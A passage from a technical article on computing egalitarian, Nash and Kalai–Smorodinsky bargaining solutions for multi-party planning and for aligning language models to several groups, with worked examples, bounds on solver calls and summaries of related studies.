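2. Run the planner once on the weighted sum of the rewards.
3. Evaluate the resulting policy for each party, which takes n evaluations.
4. Multiply each party's weight by exp(−ηgᵢ), where gᵢ is its gain in this round and η is a small step size, then rescale the weights to add up to 1. Parties with low gains end up with a larger share.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for T rounds.
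6. Return a lottery that gives each round's policy a probability of 1/T.

In the running example, dividing every utility by 12 puts them all between 0 and 1 and keeps the common unit. With η = 0.2, the planner chooses policy a in the first three rounds. Party A's weight drops each time, and in round 4 the planner switches to the compromise d. It keeps choosing d until round 18, when party C's weight has grown enough that the planner chooses c.

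By then the weights are about (0.12, 0.34, 0.54), close to the exact answer of (0.11, 0.36, 0.54). From these weights, it already follows that nobody can guarantee each party more than 2.17 points. But the lottery over the policies from the first 17 rounds gives party C only 0.82, so the policies take much longer to settle than the weights. A planner could save time by solving a small linear program for the best lottery over the policies it has already found.

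A short argument gives the number of rounds. Let v be the egalitarian value, Gᵢ party i's total gain so far, and W the sum of exp(−ηGᵢ) over all parties.

- Before the first round every total is zero, so W = n.
- In every round, the planner's policy has a weighted average gain of at least v, because the egalitarian solution would score at least v with any weights. If gains lie between 0 and 1, this lowers ln W by at least ηv − η²/8.
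- The worst-off party, with total gain G, contributes exp(−ηG) to W, so ln W can't be lower than −ηG.

After T rounds, −ηG is therefore at most ln n − T(ηv − η²/8). Dividing by ηT and rearranging gives

G/T ≥ v − ln(n)/(ηT) − η/8.

The left side is what the worst-off party gets from the final lottery. The best step size is η = √(8 ln(n)/T), which makes the shortfall √(ln(n)/(2T)). Guo, Mu and Yang (2024), in *Periodicity in Hedge-myopic system and an asymmetric NE-solving paradigm*, prove the same bound for two-player games in general. To bring the shortfall down to ε, the planner needs

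T = ln(n) / (2ε²) rounds.

| Parties | Rounds at ε = 0.05 | Evaluations at ε = 0.05 | Rounds at ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 220 | 660 | 5,490 |
| 10 | 460 | 4,600 | 11,510 |
| 1,000 | 1,380 | 1.4 million | 34,540 |
| 1,000,000 | 2,760 | 2.8 billion | 69,080 |

Going from ten parties to a million multiplies the number of solver calls by six. The number of evaluations grows faster, but once the planner knows the policy's occupancy measure, each evaluation is only a sum over state-action pairs. For the 20-state model, 2.8 billion evaluations require about 220 billion multiplications, which might take an ordinary computer a few minutes. The planner may also need data to learn the transition probabilities. Wang (2026) proves in *Near-Minimax Sample Complexity for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning under Generative Models* that the amount of data needed also grows at most logarithmically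 with the number of reward functions.

Reducing ε increases the number of rounds faster than adding parties does, since halving ε quadruples it. In the running example, a tolerance of 0.05 amounts to 0.6 points, so 220 rounds guarantee the worst-off party only 1.54 out of a possible 2.14. For three parties, the grid of weights in steps of one tenth takes only 66 solver calls, although it comes with no such guarantee. For ten parties, the same grid takes 92,378 calls, which is more than the number of rounds. When the model is small enough to write out, the linear program is better than both.

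The formula describes the worst case, and a planner can often stop earlier, once the upper and lower limits on the egalitarian value are close enough. In each round, the best weighted score gives the upper limit, and the lottery so far gives the lower one. For square games with fractional payoffs, Guo and colleagues found that if the solution uses every option on both sides and some technical conditions hold, the weights eventually repeat in a cycle, and the average of the replies over one cycle is the exact solution. In one game with three options on each side, they allowed for 500,000 rounds, but the method found the exact solution after about 80 rounds for one player and about 420 for the other. The cycle result doesn't apply to the running example, because its solution never uses policy a.

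The number of rounds in Syed and Schapire's method also grows with the logarithm of k, while the earlier method they compare it with needed a number proportional to k ln k. The computation in each round depends on the size of the MDP, not on the game's trillion deterministic policies. Another option is to evaluate only one party in each round. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019), a textbook, covers methods that learn from such limited feedback. They generally need more rounds, so they are a poor choice when a solver call takes much more computation than an evaluation.

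### Why a sample can miss the worst-off party

Sampling parties is much riskier for the egalitarian rule than for the utilitarian one. Changing one party's utility from 1 to 0 lowers the average of a million parties by one millionth, but it can lower the minimum from 1 to 0. If the planner didn't sample that party, it has no reason to avoid a policy that gives the party a utility of 0.

Suppose one person in 1,000 depends on home medical equipment and would do very badly under a power-grid policy with frequent short outages. A random sample of 1,000 people has a 37% chance of including no such person. To be 99% sure of including at least one, the designers would have to sample about 4,600 people. If only one person in a million is affected, they'd have to ask almost everyone.

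If the designers know which groups to look for, they can do better by sampling people within each group and treating the groups as the parties, so n is the number of groups. But each group is then represented only by its average, so someone who does badly in a group that does well has no effect on the result. And random sampling won't reveal a small group that the designers haven't thought of.

### Learning the policy and the weights together

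For planners that learn by trial and error, Park and colleagues (2024) developed a method that adjusts the parties' weights as the policy improves. It makes 20 copies of the neural network and trains each for one step with slightly different values of these weights. It then fits a linear function to the resulting scores to estimate which way to move the parties' weights.

A test of the adjusted-weights method used a simulated junction of four roads, with heavier traffic from the north and south. Each road's reward was negative and reflected its total waiting time, so scores closer to zero are better. The worst road scored −1,455 with adjusted weights and −2,397 with equal weights, and the four roads' scores were much closer together with adjusted weights. The final weights were 0.43 for north, 0.30 for south, 0.15 for east and 0.12 for west.

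A third method, which maximized the expected minimum utility, scored −1,837. The egalitarian rule instead maximizes the minimum of the expected utilities. The difference matters for lotteries such as a coin toss between (10, 0) and (0, 10). The toss gives each party an expected utility of 5, but one of them always ends up with 0, so the expected minimum is 0. Anyone who uses the expected minimum would see no value in the coin tosses in davidad's proposal.

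Park and colleagues' other main test is weaker evidence for the rule, because the best policy is the same under the new method and equal weights. An agent in a maze had to collect one item of the first type and three of the second. It averaged 0.96 and 2.88 with the new method, and 0.76 and 2.56 with equal weights. Since collecting all four items is best in both cases, the gap reflects how well the agent learned under each rule.

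*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Max-Min Criterion* (Byeon, Park and colleagues, 2025) replaced the 20 copies with a simple formula. It works like step 4 above, but also pulls the weights towards equality to stop them from swinging back and forth. On a junction with four objectives, this cut the training time from 346 minutes to 111 and improved the worst score from −1,681 to −1,387. With a separate objective for each of 16 lanes, the worst score improved from −23,663 to −17,334. A variant that also favours objectives related to the worst one reached −15,043.

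Training took about four times as long with 16 objectives as with 4, increasing from 87 to 356 minutes in the scenarios with uneven traffic. A simpler method that trains only on the worst objective slowed down by a similar factor, so the weight formula probably isn't the cause.

Byeon and colleagues also prove that the final policy and weights converge, with no need to average over rounds. But the proof requires an extremely strong pull towards equal weights. With four objectives, four actions, rewards of at most 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the strength must be above two million, while no party's utility can exceed 10. The weights would then stay almost exactly equal, which is close to the utilitarian solution. The evidence that the method is egalitarian therefore comes from the experiments. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* similarly alternates between policies and weights for a related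 rule, which minimizes the largest weighted shortfall from the parties' best cases.

### Language models

The same idea is also used to train language models, where the parties are usually groups of people. In their survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens*, Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report that such methods improve fairness and stop one group from dominating, but that the results depend strongly on the rule the developers choose.

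MaxMin-RLHF trains a separate reward model for each group and then trains the language model to raise the reward of whichever group is lowest. The result is therefore sensitive to errors in a single group's reward model. If a small group has provided few comparisons, its reward model may be inaccurate, and much of the language model's training will go toward raising that inaccurate reward. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) is designed to improve on this by learning what the groups have in common, since people who disagree on some answers often share underlying values.

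A less drastic option is to keep the sum but rescale each group's rewards. Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026) do this in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*. A common training method scores each answer relative to others in the same batch, which they argue favours the dominant preferences. They instead score each answer relative to the past rewards of its own preference group. Their method learned faster and reached higher rewards than the standard one, but it doesn't specifically optimise for the worst-off group, so it gives no guarantee about that group's reward.

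*Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives the clearest numbers, using groups of maths problems. In a small test on the MATH benchmark, a model given standard training solved 33.9% of the problems in the worst group at the first attempt. Giving more weight to groups with poor results raised this to 37.7%, but the weight became concentrated on about 12 groups. A version that corrects for noise in the group scores spread the weight over about 24 groups and reached 39.6%.

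Maths problems are an easy case, because each one has a correct answer and the developers can generate as many attempts as they like. When the parties are groups of people, every evaluation in step 3 relies on a model of what the group wants. By the formula above, going from 12 groups to 24 would increase the number of rounds by only 28%, but the developers would have to learn the preferences of 12 more groups.

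## The Nash solution: a concave problem solved by repeated reweighting

The Nash rule maximizes the product of all parties' gains, whereas the egalitarian rule depends only on the worst-off party's gain. Under the Nash rule, gains are compared proportionally, so doubling one party's gain makes up for halving another's. As with the egalitarian solution, the Nash solution can be found by running an ordinary single-reward planner repeatedly. Each run weights each party's reward by one over its current gain, and also shows at most how far the current result is from the best one.

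### From a product to a sum of logarithms

A product of n gains is awkward to maximize directly, but its logarithm is a sum:

maximize Σ ln(Σ x(z) · rᵢ(z) − δᵢ), where the outer sum runs over the parties

and x must be a possible occupancy measure. The logarithm rises whenever the product rises, so both have the same solution.

The problem is concave, so a mixture of two policies scores at least as high as the average of their scores. This is because each party's gain is linear in x, the logarithm is concave, and a sum of concave functions is concave. Suppose two policies give two parties gains of (1, 4) and (4, 1). Each policy has a sum of logarithms of 1.39. A coin toss between them gives (2.5, 2.5) on average, which has a sum of 1.83. Because of concavity, a search can't get stuck at an inferior local optimum here either. Only one set of gains is best, although several policies may produce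 it.

Planning with an objective like this is called concave utility reinforcement learning. *Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory* (2024) explains that it uses the same polytope of occupancy measures as ordinary planning but replaces the linear objective with a concave one. The problem here has the same variables and equations as the utilitarian linear program, with one logarithm per party in the objective. For a small model, standard convex-optimization software can solve it directly.

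### One solver call per step

For larger models, a planner can use a method that Marguerite Frank and Philip Wolfe published in 1956. It replaces the curved objective with its slope at the current point, finds the best solution for that slope, and moves towards it. Here the slope for a state-action pair z is Σ rᵢ(z)/gᵢ, which is a weighted sum of the parties' rewards. *Active Coverage for PAC Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the same connection for concave objectives in general: each update amounts to solving the MDP with the slope as its reward. For the Nash solution, the steps are:

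1. Start with a lottery that gives every party a positive gain.
2. Give each party a weight of 1/gᵢ, where gᵢ is its gain from the current lottery.
3. Run the planner once on the weighted sum of the rewards.
4. Evaluate the resulting policy for each party.
5. Mix this policy into the lottery, with whatever probability makes the product of gains largest.
6. Go back to step 2, unless the stopping test below shows that the lottery is good enough.

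Step 5 is a search over a single number, so it needs no solver calls. The parties' reward units still don't matter, because doubling all of party A's rewards halves its weight.

In the running example, an equal lottery over the four policies gives the parties 4.25, 2.25 and 1.25. The table shows the steps that follow.

| Lottery | Gains of A, B, C | Weights | Scores of a, b, c, d | Best score − 3 | Product |
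|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | (4.25, 2.25, 1.25) | (0.235, 0.444, 0.800) | 2.82, 2.67, 3.20, 3.31 | 0.31 | 11.95 |
| All d | (5, 3, 1) | (0.200, 0.333, 1.000) | 2.40, 2.00, 4.00, 3.00 | 1.00 | 15.00 |
| 8/9 d, 1/9 c | (4.44, 2.67, 1.33) | (0.225, 0.375, 0.750) | 2.70, 2.25, 3.00, 3.00 | 0 | 15.80 |

Policy d has the highest score in the first row, 5/4.25 + 3/2.25 + 1/1.25 = 3.31, so the method moves towards d. The product of the parties' points rises all the way to d, so d replaces the old lottery completely. But d gives party C only 1 point, so C's weight rises to 1 and policy c now has the highest score. Choosing c with probability p gives the parties 5(1 − p), 3(1 − p) and 1 + 3p. Their product is largest at p = 1/9, which gives the Nash solution. The planner needs two solver calls to find it and a third to confirm it.

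As with the egalitarian rule, the final weights don't determine the policy, because c and d have the same score in the last row. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (2021) proves that for some MDPs and objectives of this type, no fixed reward function has the same best policies as the original problem. The planner therefore has to keep the lottery or the equivalent single randomized policy.

### Knowing when to stop

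With weights of 1/gᵢ, the current lottery scores n, because each party contributes gᵢ/gᵢ = 1. The solver call finds the highest score that any policy can reach. The lottery is optimal if that score is also n, and nearly optimal if it is slightly higher.

The reason is that ln(y) is never more than y − 1. Let hᵢ be party i's gain under some other policy or lottery. Then

ln(hᵢ) − ln(gᵢ) = ln(hᵢ/gᵢ) ≤ hᵢ/gᵢ − 1.

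When we add this up over the parties, the left side becomes the improvement in the sum of logarithms, and the right side becomes the alternative's weighted gain minus n. The solver's policy has the highest possible weighted gain, so that gain minus n limits how much the sum can still improve. It also limits what any alternative could offer the parties, in percentage terms. Zhao (2026) uses this inequality in *Nash Gradient Aggregation as Risk Budgeting* to prove that a Nash-weighted training step is optimal.

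For the equal lottery, the limit is 0.31, so the best possible product is at most e^0.31 times the current one, or 16.3. A tighter limit comes from the average of the ratios hᵢ/gᵢ, which is at most 3.31/3. A product of three numbers with a given average is largest when they are equal, so the product can grow by a factor of at most (3.31/3)³. This lowers the limit to 16.05, fairly close to the true maximum of 15.80.

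The limit can get worse from one step to the next even when the product improves, as in the example, where it rose from 0.31 to 1.00. Earlier limits remain valid, so the planner should keep the lowest one. Together with the 16.05 from the first row, the second row already shows that policy d alone is within 7% of the best product.

If the disagreement utilities aren't zero, the planner has to subtract Σ δᵢ/gᵢ from the solver's score before comparing it with n. More importantly, the test assumes the solver has found the best policy. If the solver guarantees only that no policy beats its answer by more than 2%, the planner has to raise the solver's score by 2% before using it. A solver that learns by trial and error usually guarantees nothing, so the lottery can pass the test just because the solver missed a better policy.

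### How the number of calls grows

Most analyses of the Frank–Wolfe method assume that the slope of the objective can't change too quickly, but the slope of a logarithm grows without limit near zero. Zhao and Freund (2020), in *Analysis of the Frank-Wolfe Method for Convex Composite Optimization*, analyzed sums of logarithms without this assumption. To bring the sum within ε of its maximum, their version of the method needs a number of solver calls that grows as n²/ε, plus terms that matter less when ε is small.

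By that formula, going from ten parties to 100 multiplies the calls by 100 if the total error allowed stays the same. But the sum then has ten times as many terms, and if the planner allows the same error per party, the calls increase only tenfold. The egalitarian method's calls grow only with the logarithm of n, but halving its tolerance quadruples them, while halving the Nash method's tolerance doubles its calls. The two tolerances measure different things, so the totals aren't directly comparable, but neither grows exponentially with the number of parties, as the size of the frontier can.

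Every solver call can add a policy to the lottery, so after 1,000 calls the lottery might contain hundreds of policies, although n are enough. As with the egalitarian rule, the planner can solve the problem again over only the policies already found. This takes no further solver calls and may shorten the lottery.

### Parties with almost nothing to gain

Suppose that party C's utilities in the running example were 1,000 times smaller, so that its best case was worth 0.004. The Nash solution would still be 8/9 on d and 1/9 on c, but C's final weight would be 750 instead of 0.75. This is harmless if the numbers are exact. But if the estimate of C's gain could be off by 0.01, the planner couldn't tell whether the true gain was positive. C's weight, and the policy chosen with it, would then depend mostly on the estimation error.

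There is also a moral difficulty if the small numbers mean that C hardly cares about the outcome, because A and B then each give up a ninth of what they would get from d for C's sake. If C's best case were exactly zero, every policy would have a product of zero, so the rule couldn't choose between them and the designers would have to remove C. The Nash solution for A and B alone is a coin toss between policies a and b, which gives them 6 and 3. Reducing C's best case from 0.004 to 0 would therefore change the solution from one that mostly chooses the compromise to one that never does.

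Programmers often handle small gains by adding a constant or setting a minimum. *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data* (Benac, Ma and colleagues, 2026) keeps payoffs slightly above zero when maximizing a sum of logarithms. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a family of welfare functions, including the logarithm, to decide whose feedback to collect. It adds 0.5 to utilities that lie between 0 and 1, so with the logarithm the worst-served person can get at most three times the weight of the best-served one. The paper's experiments use other members of the family, so they don't show how well the logarithm works.

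Adding a constant that is large compared with the gains changes the rule itself, because it has the same effect as lowering everyone's disagreement utility by that amount. In the running example, adding 0.5 to each gain changes the outcome from (4.44, 2.67, 1.33) to (4.78, 2.87, 1.13), and adding 10 changes it to (9.2, 1.2, 0.4). With a constant of 16 or more, the outcome is (12, 0, 0), the same as under the utilitarian rule. The units matter again, because the same constant is large on one party's scale and small on another's.

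### Choosing the disagreement point

The Nash rule also fails if no policy is better than disagreement for everyone. Suppose the parties will keep an existing arrangement that gives them (5, 3, 2) if they can't agree. With weights of 3, 4 and 9, that arrangement scores 45 and none of the four policies scores more than 36, so no lottery over them can make all three parties better off.

Compared with the existing arrangement, policy a gives the three parties gains of 7, −3 and −2. The product of these gains is 42 because the two minus signs cancel, so a program that maximizes the product without checking for negative gains could recommend policy a, even though it makes two of the parties worse off.

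The planner can check for this by solving the egalitarian problem first. If the worst-off party's gain is positive, the Nash problem has a solution, and the egalitarian policy can be the starting lottery in step 1. If it isn't, the parties should probably keep their existing arrangement, or check whether they've overestimated what it gives them.

The Nash solution requires an estimate of what each party would get without a deal, called the disagreement point, and researchers estimate it in very different ways. Benac and colleagues use a "No Negotiation" baseline, in which each party chooses its own commitments without exchanging offers. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) compares each person's welfare with what they'd get from a random choice between two options. *Nash-Bargaining HalpernSGD via Limited-Memory MultiLRSGA* (2026) divides a model's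 parameters among the objectives and uses an approximate equilibrium in which each objective's share of the parameters serves only that objective. Finding this equilibrium requires a separate training phase before bargaining can start.

The estimate of a party's disagreement utility affects who gets what. If party C's disagreement utility in the running example were 0.5 instead of 0, the Nash solution would put 7/9 on d and 2/9 on c, and the parties would get (3.89, 2.33, 1.67). C would gain 0.33, A would lose 0.56, and B would lose 0.33. A party that reports its own disagreement utility therefore has a reason to exaggerate how well it would do without a deal.

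### Learning what the parties want

So far, the planner has known each party's rewards. Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, gave one of the first theoretical accounts of how to apply the Nash rule when it has to learn them from human feedback. They first circulated the paper in March 2024 and have since revised it. (The name "Nash" can be confusing here. As the survey by Cai and colleagues shows, alignment researchers often use it for a Nash equilibrium, such as a policy that people prefer to any rival at least half the time. That isn't a bargaining solution.)

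Zhong and colleagues illustrate the problem with two parties of equal size and three options, A, B and C. The first party values them at 1, ½ and 0, and the second at 0, ½ and 1. If the developers pool everyone's comparisons, each option wins exactly half the time against each of the others, so a single reward model gives all three the same score. If they learn a separate reward for each party, the Nash rule picks B, which gives both parties ½. Zhong and colleagues consider only deterministic policies in this part of their work. If lotteries were allowed, a coin toss between A and C would be just as good, since it also gives each party ½ on average.

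The method learns all the parties' rewards together, assuming they depend on a small number of shared features. It then computes a range of plausible rewards for each party and scores every policy by its Nash product under the least favourable rewards in those ranges. This avoids policies that look good only because there's little data about them. The bound on the error shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons per party, so halving it takes four times as many comparisons.

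The method adds a constant to all rewards to keep them positive, and Zhong and colleagues point out that different constants can lead to different policies. Feedback that compares two answers can't help developers choose the constant, because the constant cancels out of the comparison. Such feedback shows which answer a party prefers, and to some extent how strongly, but not whether either answer is better than having no agreement. Developers need another source of information for that.

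*GTAlign* (2025) defines social welfare as the square root of the product of two parties' welfare, the user's and the language model's. The square root doesn't change which outcome ranks first. But averaging such products over many conversations isn't the same as multiplying the average gains, and maximizing the average product is computationally hard in general.

### Bargaining over each training step

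For a large language model, each solver call in the Frank–Wolfe method would be a complete training run, and thousands of runs would be too expensive. Developers can instead update the reward weights during a single run. The gradient of the sum of logarithms equals the ordinary gradient for a combined reward with weights 1/gᵢ, so each training step needs only one gradient. *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) mentions a similar 2022 theorem for concave objectives, in which the reward changes with the policy.

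The best-known method, Nash-MTL, instead treats each training step as a separate negotiation. Aviv Navon and colleagues introduced it in 2022 for training one model on several tasks. An objective's gain is the rate at which it improves along the step, and the disagreement point is the unchanged model. Nash-MTL takes the step with the largest product of gains among all steps of a given length. Zhao shows that each objective's weight is again one over its gain, but now the gain is from a single step.

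Suppose two objectives have perpendicular gradients of lengths 1 and 10. With equal weights, the step goes almost entirely in the second objective's direction. If the step has length √2, the objectives improve at rates of 0.14 and 14.1. The Nash weights are 1 and 0.1, and a step of the same length then gives rates of 1 and 10. The first objective improves about seven times as fast as with equal weights, and the second about 30% more slowly.

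Zhao proves that these weights exist exactly when some direction improves every objective. The same equation comes up in finance when investors want each asset to contribute a set share of a portfolio's risk, so existing portfolio software can find the weights. Zhao also shows that, for smooth objectives and a suitable step size, roughly correct weights still improve every objective at every step. Training stops once no direction improves them all, but the resulting model may not have the largest product of total gains. Where training stops depends on its starting point and path.

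*Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (Lu and Jiang, 2026) compares Nash-MTL with eight other ways to weight objectives when training language models. Its version of Nash-MTL computes one gradient per objective at every step, approximately solves for the weights in 20 iterations, and caps each weight at 1,000. It needs three gradients per step for three objectives and would need 100 for 100 parties, whereas fixed weights need only one.

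In one test, a model with 1.5 billion parameters was trained to follow instructions. The table shows scores averaged over three runs for Nash-MTL and for two sets of fixed weights. The last column is the product of these averages, which amounts to setting the disagreement point at zero.

| Weights | Helpfulness | Following instructions | Conciseness | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash-MTL | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.96 | 0.41 |
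| Equal | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Fixed at 55%, 25%, 20% | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.96 | 0.58 |

Nash-MTL had the lowest product of the three. Its difference from equal weights is small and might be chance, because its helpfulness score had a standard deviation of 0.31 across runs, compared with 0.03 for equal weights. Its difference from the third row is larger, but someone would have to know to try those weights.

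In tests on maths problems, with accuracy, clarity and conciseness as the objectives, the results depended on the model. With two Qwen2.5 models, accuracy under Nash-MTL fell by at least 10 percentage points from its peak while the answers became shorter, and one model ended up less accurate than before training. With Qwen3-1.7B, Nash-MTL improved accuracy and clarity and shortened the answers, while accuracy under equal weights fell 20 points from its peak. These are single runs, so they're weak evidence.

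In theory, a Nash-weighted step should never make an objective worse if the step is small and the gradients are accurate, but Lu and Jiang had to estimate the gradients from batches of sampled answers. Some of the decline may also be unrelated to competing objectives, because a Qwen2.5 model trained only for accuracy still lost 6 points from its peak.

The objectives were also much simpler than the interests of real parties. In the instruction test, two of the three objectives measure length: the helpfulness score is a word count capped at 150, and the conciseness score rewards answers shorter than average.

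## The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution: one best case per party, then a common share

The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives every party the same share of its largest possible gain. A planner first computes that maximum for each party, which takes one solver call per party, and then solves the egalitarian problem with each party's gain divided by its maximum. With three or more parties, the rule has a theoretical weakness that takes more computation to repair.

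### Finding the best cases

The computation has three steps:

1. Run the planner once for each party, using only that party's reward. The utility party i gets from the resulting policy is its best case, Iᵢ.
2. Divide each party's gain by Iᵢ − δᵢ, so that disagreement is worth 0 and the best case is worth 1.
3. Maximize s, subject to Σ x(z) · rᵢ(z) − δᵢ ≥ s(Iᵢ − δᵢ) for every party i.

Step 3 is a linear program of the same size as the egalitarian one. If the model is too large to write out, the planner can instead repeatedly raise the weights of parties that are doing badly, as in the egalitarian method. This takes ln(n)/(2ε²) rounds, for a total of n + ln(n)/(2ε²) solver calls. The tolerance ε is a share of each party's best case, so 0.05 means five percentage points.

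| Parties | Calls for the best cases | Calls for the common share, ε = 0.05 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 220 | 223 |
| 10 | 10 | 460 | 470 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,380 | 2,380 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 2,760 | 1,002,760 |

The best-case calls don't depend on each other, so n computers can make them all in the time one call takes. The calls for the common share have to run in sequence, because the weights in each round depend on the gains in earlier rounds. With more than roughly 1,500 parties, finding the best cases takes more calls than finding the share. These figures assume that no policy leaves a party below its disagreement utility. If a policy could lower a party's utility by as much as the party's best case would raise it, the rescaled gains would run from −1 to 1 and the planner would need four times as many rounds.

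*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) calls the choice between the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules "a choice of axiom rather than of optimiser". The choice still affects the computation, because only the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule needs each party's best case, and finding these takes n extra calls.

Combining several parties' rewards in one call doesn't replace the separate calls needed to find each party's best case. In the running example, a call with equal weights returns policy a, with a score of 12. Since no utility is negative, no party can get more than 12, but the best cases of B and C are only 6 and 4. Parties with identical interests can share a call, so if a million people fall into 50 such groups, 50 calls are enough.

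The policies from step 1 are also a good starting point for computing the bargaining solution. If gains are never negative, a lottery that picks each of these policies with probability 1/n guarantees every party at least 1/n of its best case, so the common share can't be lower than 1/n.

Some theorists define the best case more narrowly, counting only outcomes that leave every other party at least as well off as disagreement. *Stability, Fairness and Random Walks in the Bargaining Problem* (Kapeller and Steinerberger, 2017) gives an example where this matters. Two parties can reach any nonnegative utilities (x, y) with x at most 1 and y at most 1 − x/2, and disagreement gives them (0.2, 0.1). The second party can get 1, but only if the first gets 0. Under the narrower definition, the first party must get at least 0.2, so the second party's best case is 0.9.

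The narrower definition gives (0.73, 0.63), which is Kapeller and Steinerberger's answer, and the wider one gives (0.69, 0.65). The narrower definition also takes more computation because each best case must satisfy n − 1 conditions about the other parties. The planner therefore needs a linear program or a search over weights for each party instead of a single solver call.

### The share in the running example

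The three best-case calls return policies a, b and c, which are worth 12 to the first party, 6 to the second and 4 to the third, respectively. After rescaling, a is worth (1, 0, 0), b is worth (0, 1, 0), c is worth (0, 0, 1) and the compromise d is worth (5/12, 1/2, 1/4). An equal lottery over a, b and c already gives each party a third of its best case.

Policy d gives party B half of its best case, a larger share than A or C gets. A better lottery should therefore use d most of the time and top up A and C with their own policies. If it never uses b, the three shares are

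- pₐ + (5/12)p_d for party A,
- (1/2)p_d for party B, and
- p_c + (1/4)p_d for party C.

Setting all three equal to s gives p_d = 2s, pₐ = s/6 and p_c = s/2. The probabilities must add up to 1, so 8s/3 = 1 and s = 3/8. The lottery puts 1/16 on a, 3/16 on c and 3/4 on d, and the parties get 4.5, 2.25 and 1.5.

No lottery can give all three parties a share larger than 3/8. With weights of 3/8, 1/4 and 3/8 on the rescaled gains, policies a, c and d each score 3/8, and b scores 1/4. A lottery's score is a weighted average of these scores, so it can't exceed 3/8. Because the party weights sum to 1, a lottery that gave every party more than 3/8 would also score more than 3/8, which is impossible.

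### When equal shares leave a gain unclaimed

Kalai and Smorodinsky proved in 1975 that, for two parties, their solution is the only rule with four properties. The outcome is Pareto optimal, parties in symmetrical positions get the same, the units don't matter, and new policies never make a party worse off if everyone's best case stays the same (monotonicity). The Nash solution lacks the last property. In one of Kapeller and Steinerberger's examples, extra options change the Nash outcome from (0.7, 0.7) to (0.8, 0.65), which makes the second party worse off. The Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome stays at (0.7, 0.7).

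In *An Impossibility Result Concerning n-Person Bargaining Games* (1979), the economist Alvin Roth showed that this doesn't carry over to larger groups. Suppose three parties can choose policy X, worth (0, 1, 1), policy Y, worth (1, 0, 1), disagreement, worth (0, 0, 0), or any lottery over the three. Every party's best case is 1. Party A's share is the probability of Y, party B's is the probability of X, and party C's is the sum of the two. The three shares are equal only if both probabilities are zero. A rule that requires exactly equal shares therefore leaves everyone with nothing, although a coin toss between X and Y would give them (½, ½, 1).

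The "at least" sign in step 3 prevents this, because it lets party C have more than the common share. But, as with the egalitarian rule, it doesn't require the planner to give C more. If there were also wasteful versions of X and Y, worth only ½ to party C, (½, ½, ½) and (½, ½, 1) would score equally in the linear program.

Roth also proved that no other rule can satisfy all the properties. In a slightly simplified version of his argument, only X and Y are available at first, and every Pareto-optimal lottery gives party C its best case of 1. Adding policy Z, worth (1, 1, 0), puts the parties in symmetrical positions, so a symmetric and Pareto-optimal rule has to give each of them ⅔. Nobody's best case has changed, but party C has lost a third of its utility because a new policy became available, so the rule isn't monotonic.

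This argument doesn't use the property about units, so giving that up wouldn't help. Garcia-Segarra and Gines-Vilar (2015) proved in *The impossibility of Paretian monotonic solutions* that giving up symmetry doesn't help either. With three or more parties, the designers have to choose between monotonicity and Pareto optimality. Monotonicity is probably easier to give up. Policy Z lets A and B both reach their best cases without C, so it isn't obviously unfair that C's position gets weaker.

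The standard repair, called the lexicographic or "leximin" version of the rule, keeps Pareto optimality. It maximizes the lowest share, then the second-lowest without reducing the lowest, and so on, so it chooses (½, ½, 1) over (½, ½, ½). Imai (1983) proved in *Individual Monotonicity and Lexicographic Maxmin Solution* that it is the only rule that satisfies a modified list of properties. Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026) explain in *Maximin Relative Improvement* that the new monotonicity property protects a party only if the new policies leave unchanged what the other parties can achieve among themselves. Policy Z fails that condition because A and B couldn't both get 1 before it was added.

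### What the repair costs

The repair is often unnecessary, and the planner can sometimes tell this from the final party weights. If every party's weight is positive, the outcome is Pareto optimal, as with the faces of the frontier. The weights in the running example are 3/8, 1/4 and 3/8, so it needs no repair. In Roth's example with X and Y, party C's weight is zero, so the planner has to check further.

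For a model small enough to write out, the planner can find the leximin solution by repeating the linear program. After each round, it tests which parties' shares can't rise further, fixes those, and maximizes the lowest share among the rest. Each round fixes at least one share, so n parties need at most n rounds. If each test takes its own linear program, ten parties need at most 65 programs, which is still very little computation, but a thousand parties could need about 500,000.

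Hartman, Aumann and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing Leximin Fairness to Utilitarian Optimization*, deal with planners that can only maximize a weighted sum. Their method also has n rounds. Round t uses repeated solver calls to maximize the total of the t lowest utilities while keeping the totals from earlier rounds. They prove that the running time is polynomial in n and in the solver's running time, and that the final lottery includes only polynomially many policies. The repair therefore avoids the exponential growth of the frontier, but the number of calls grows faster than n + ln(n)/(2ε²).

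Hartman and colleagues also show that an imperfect solver can still give an approximate answer. If the solver always gets at least 90% of the best weighted sum, the lottery is leximin to within the same factor. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule adds a further error, because the solver's value for each party's best case could also be up to 10% too low. The method assumes that utilities are never negative, so the developers would have to exclude any policy that leaves a party worse off than disagreement would.

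### Expensive problems with many objectives

The main experiments with this rule come from engineering, where the "parties" are objectives such as speed and accuracy. In *The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution for many-objective Bayesian optimization*, Binois, Picheny and colleagues (2019) studied problems where testing one design can take half an hour, so at most a few hundred tests are practical. That is too few to map a frontier with eight or nine objectives, and almost every design would be on the frontier anyway, so they proposed computing only the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution.

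Bayesian optimization fits a statistical model to the designs tested so far. The model predicts how an untested design will score on each objective and how uncertain that prediction is, and the method uses this to choose the next test. Binois and colleagues' simpler algorithm works in cycles:

1. For each objective, test the design with the largest expected improvement over the best score so far. These tests estimate the ideal point.
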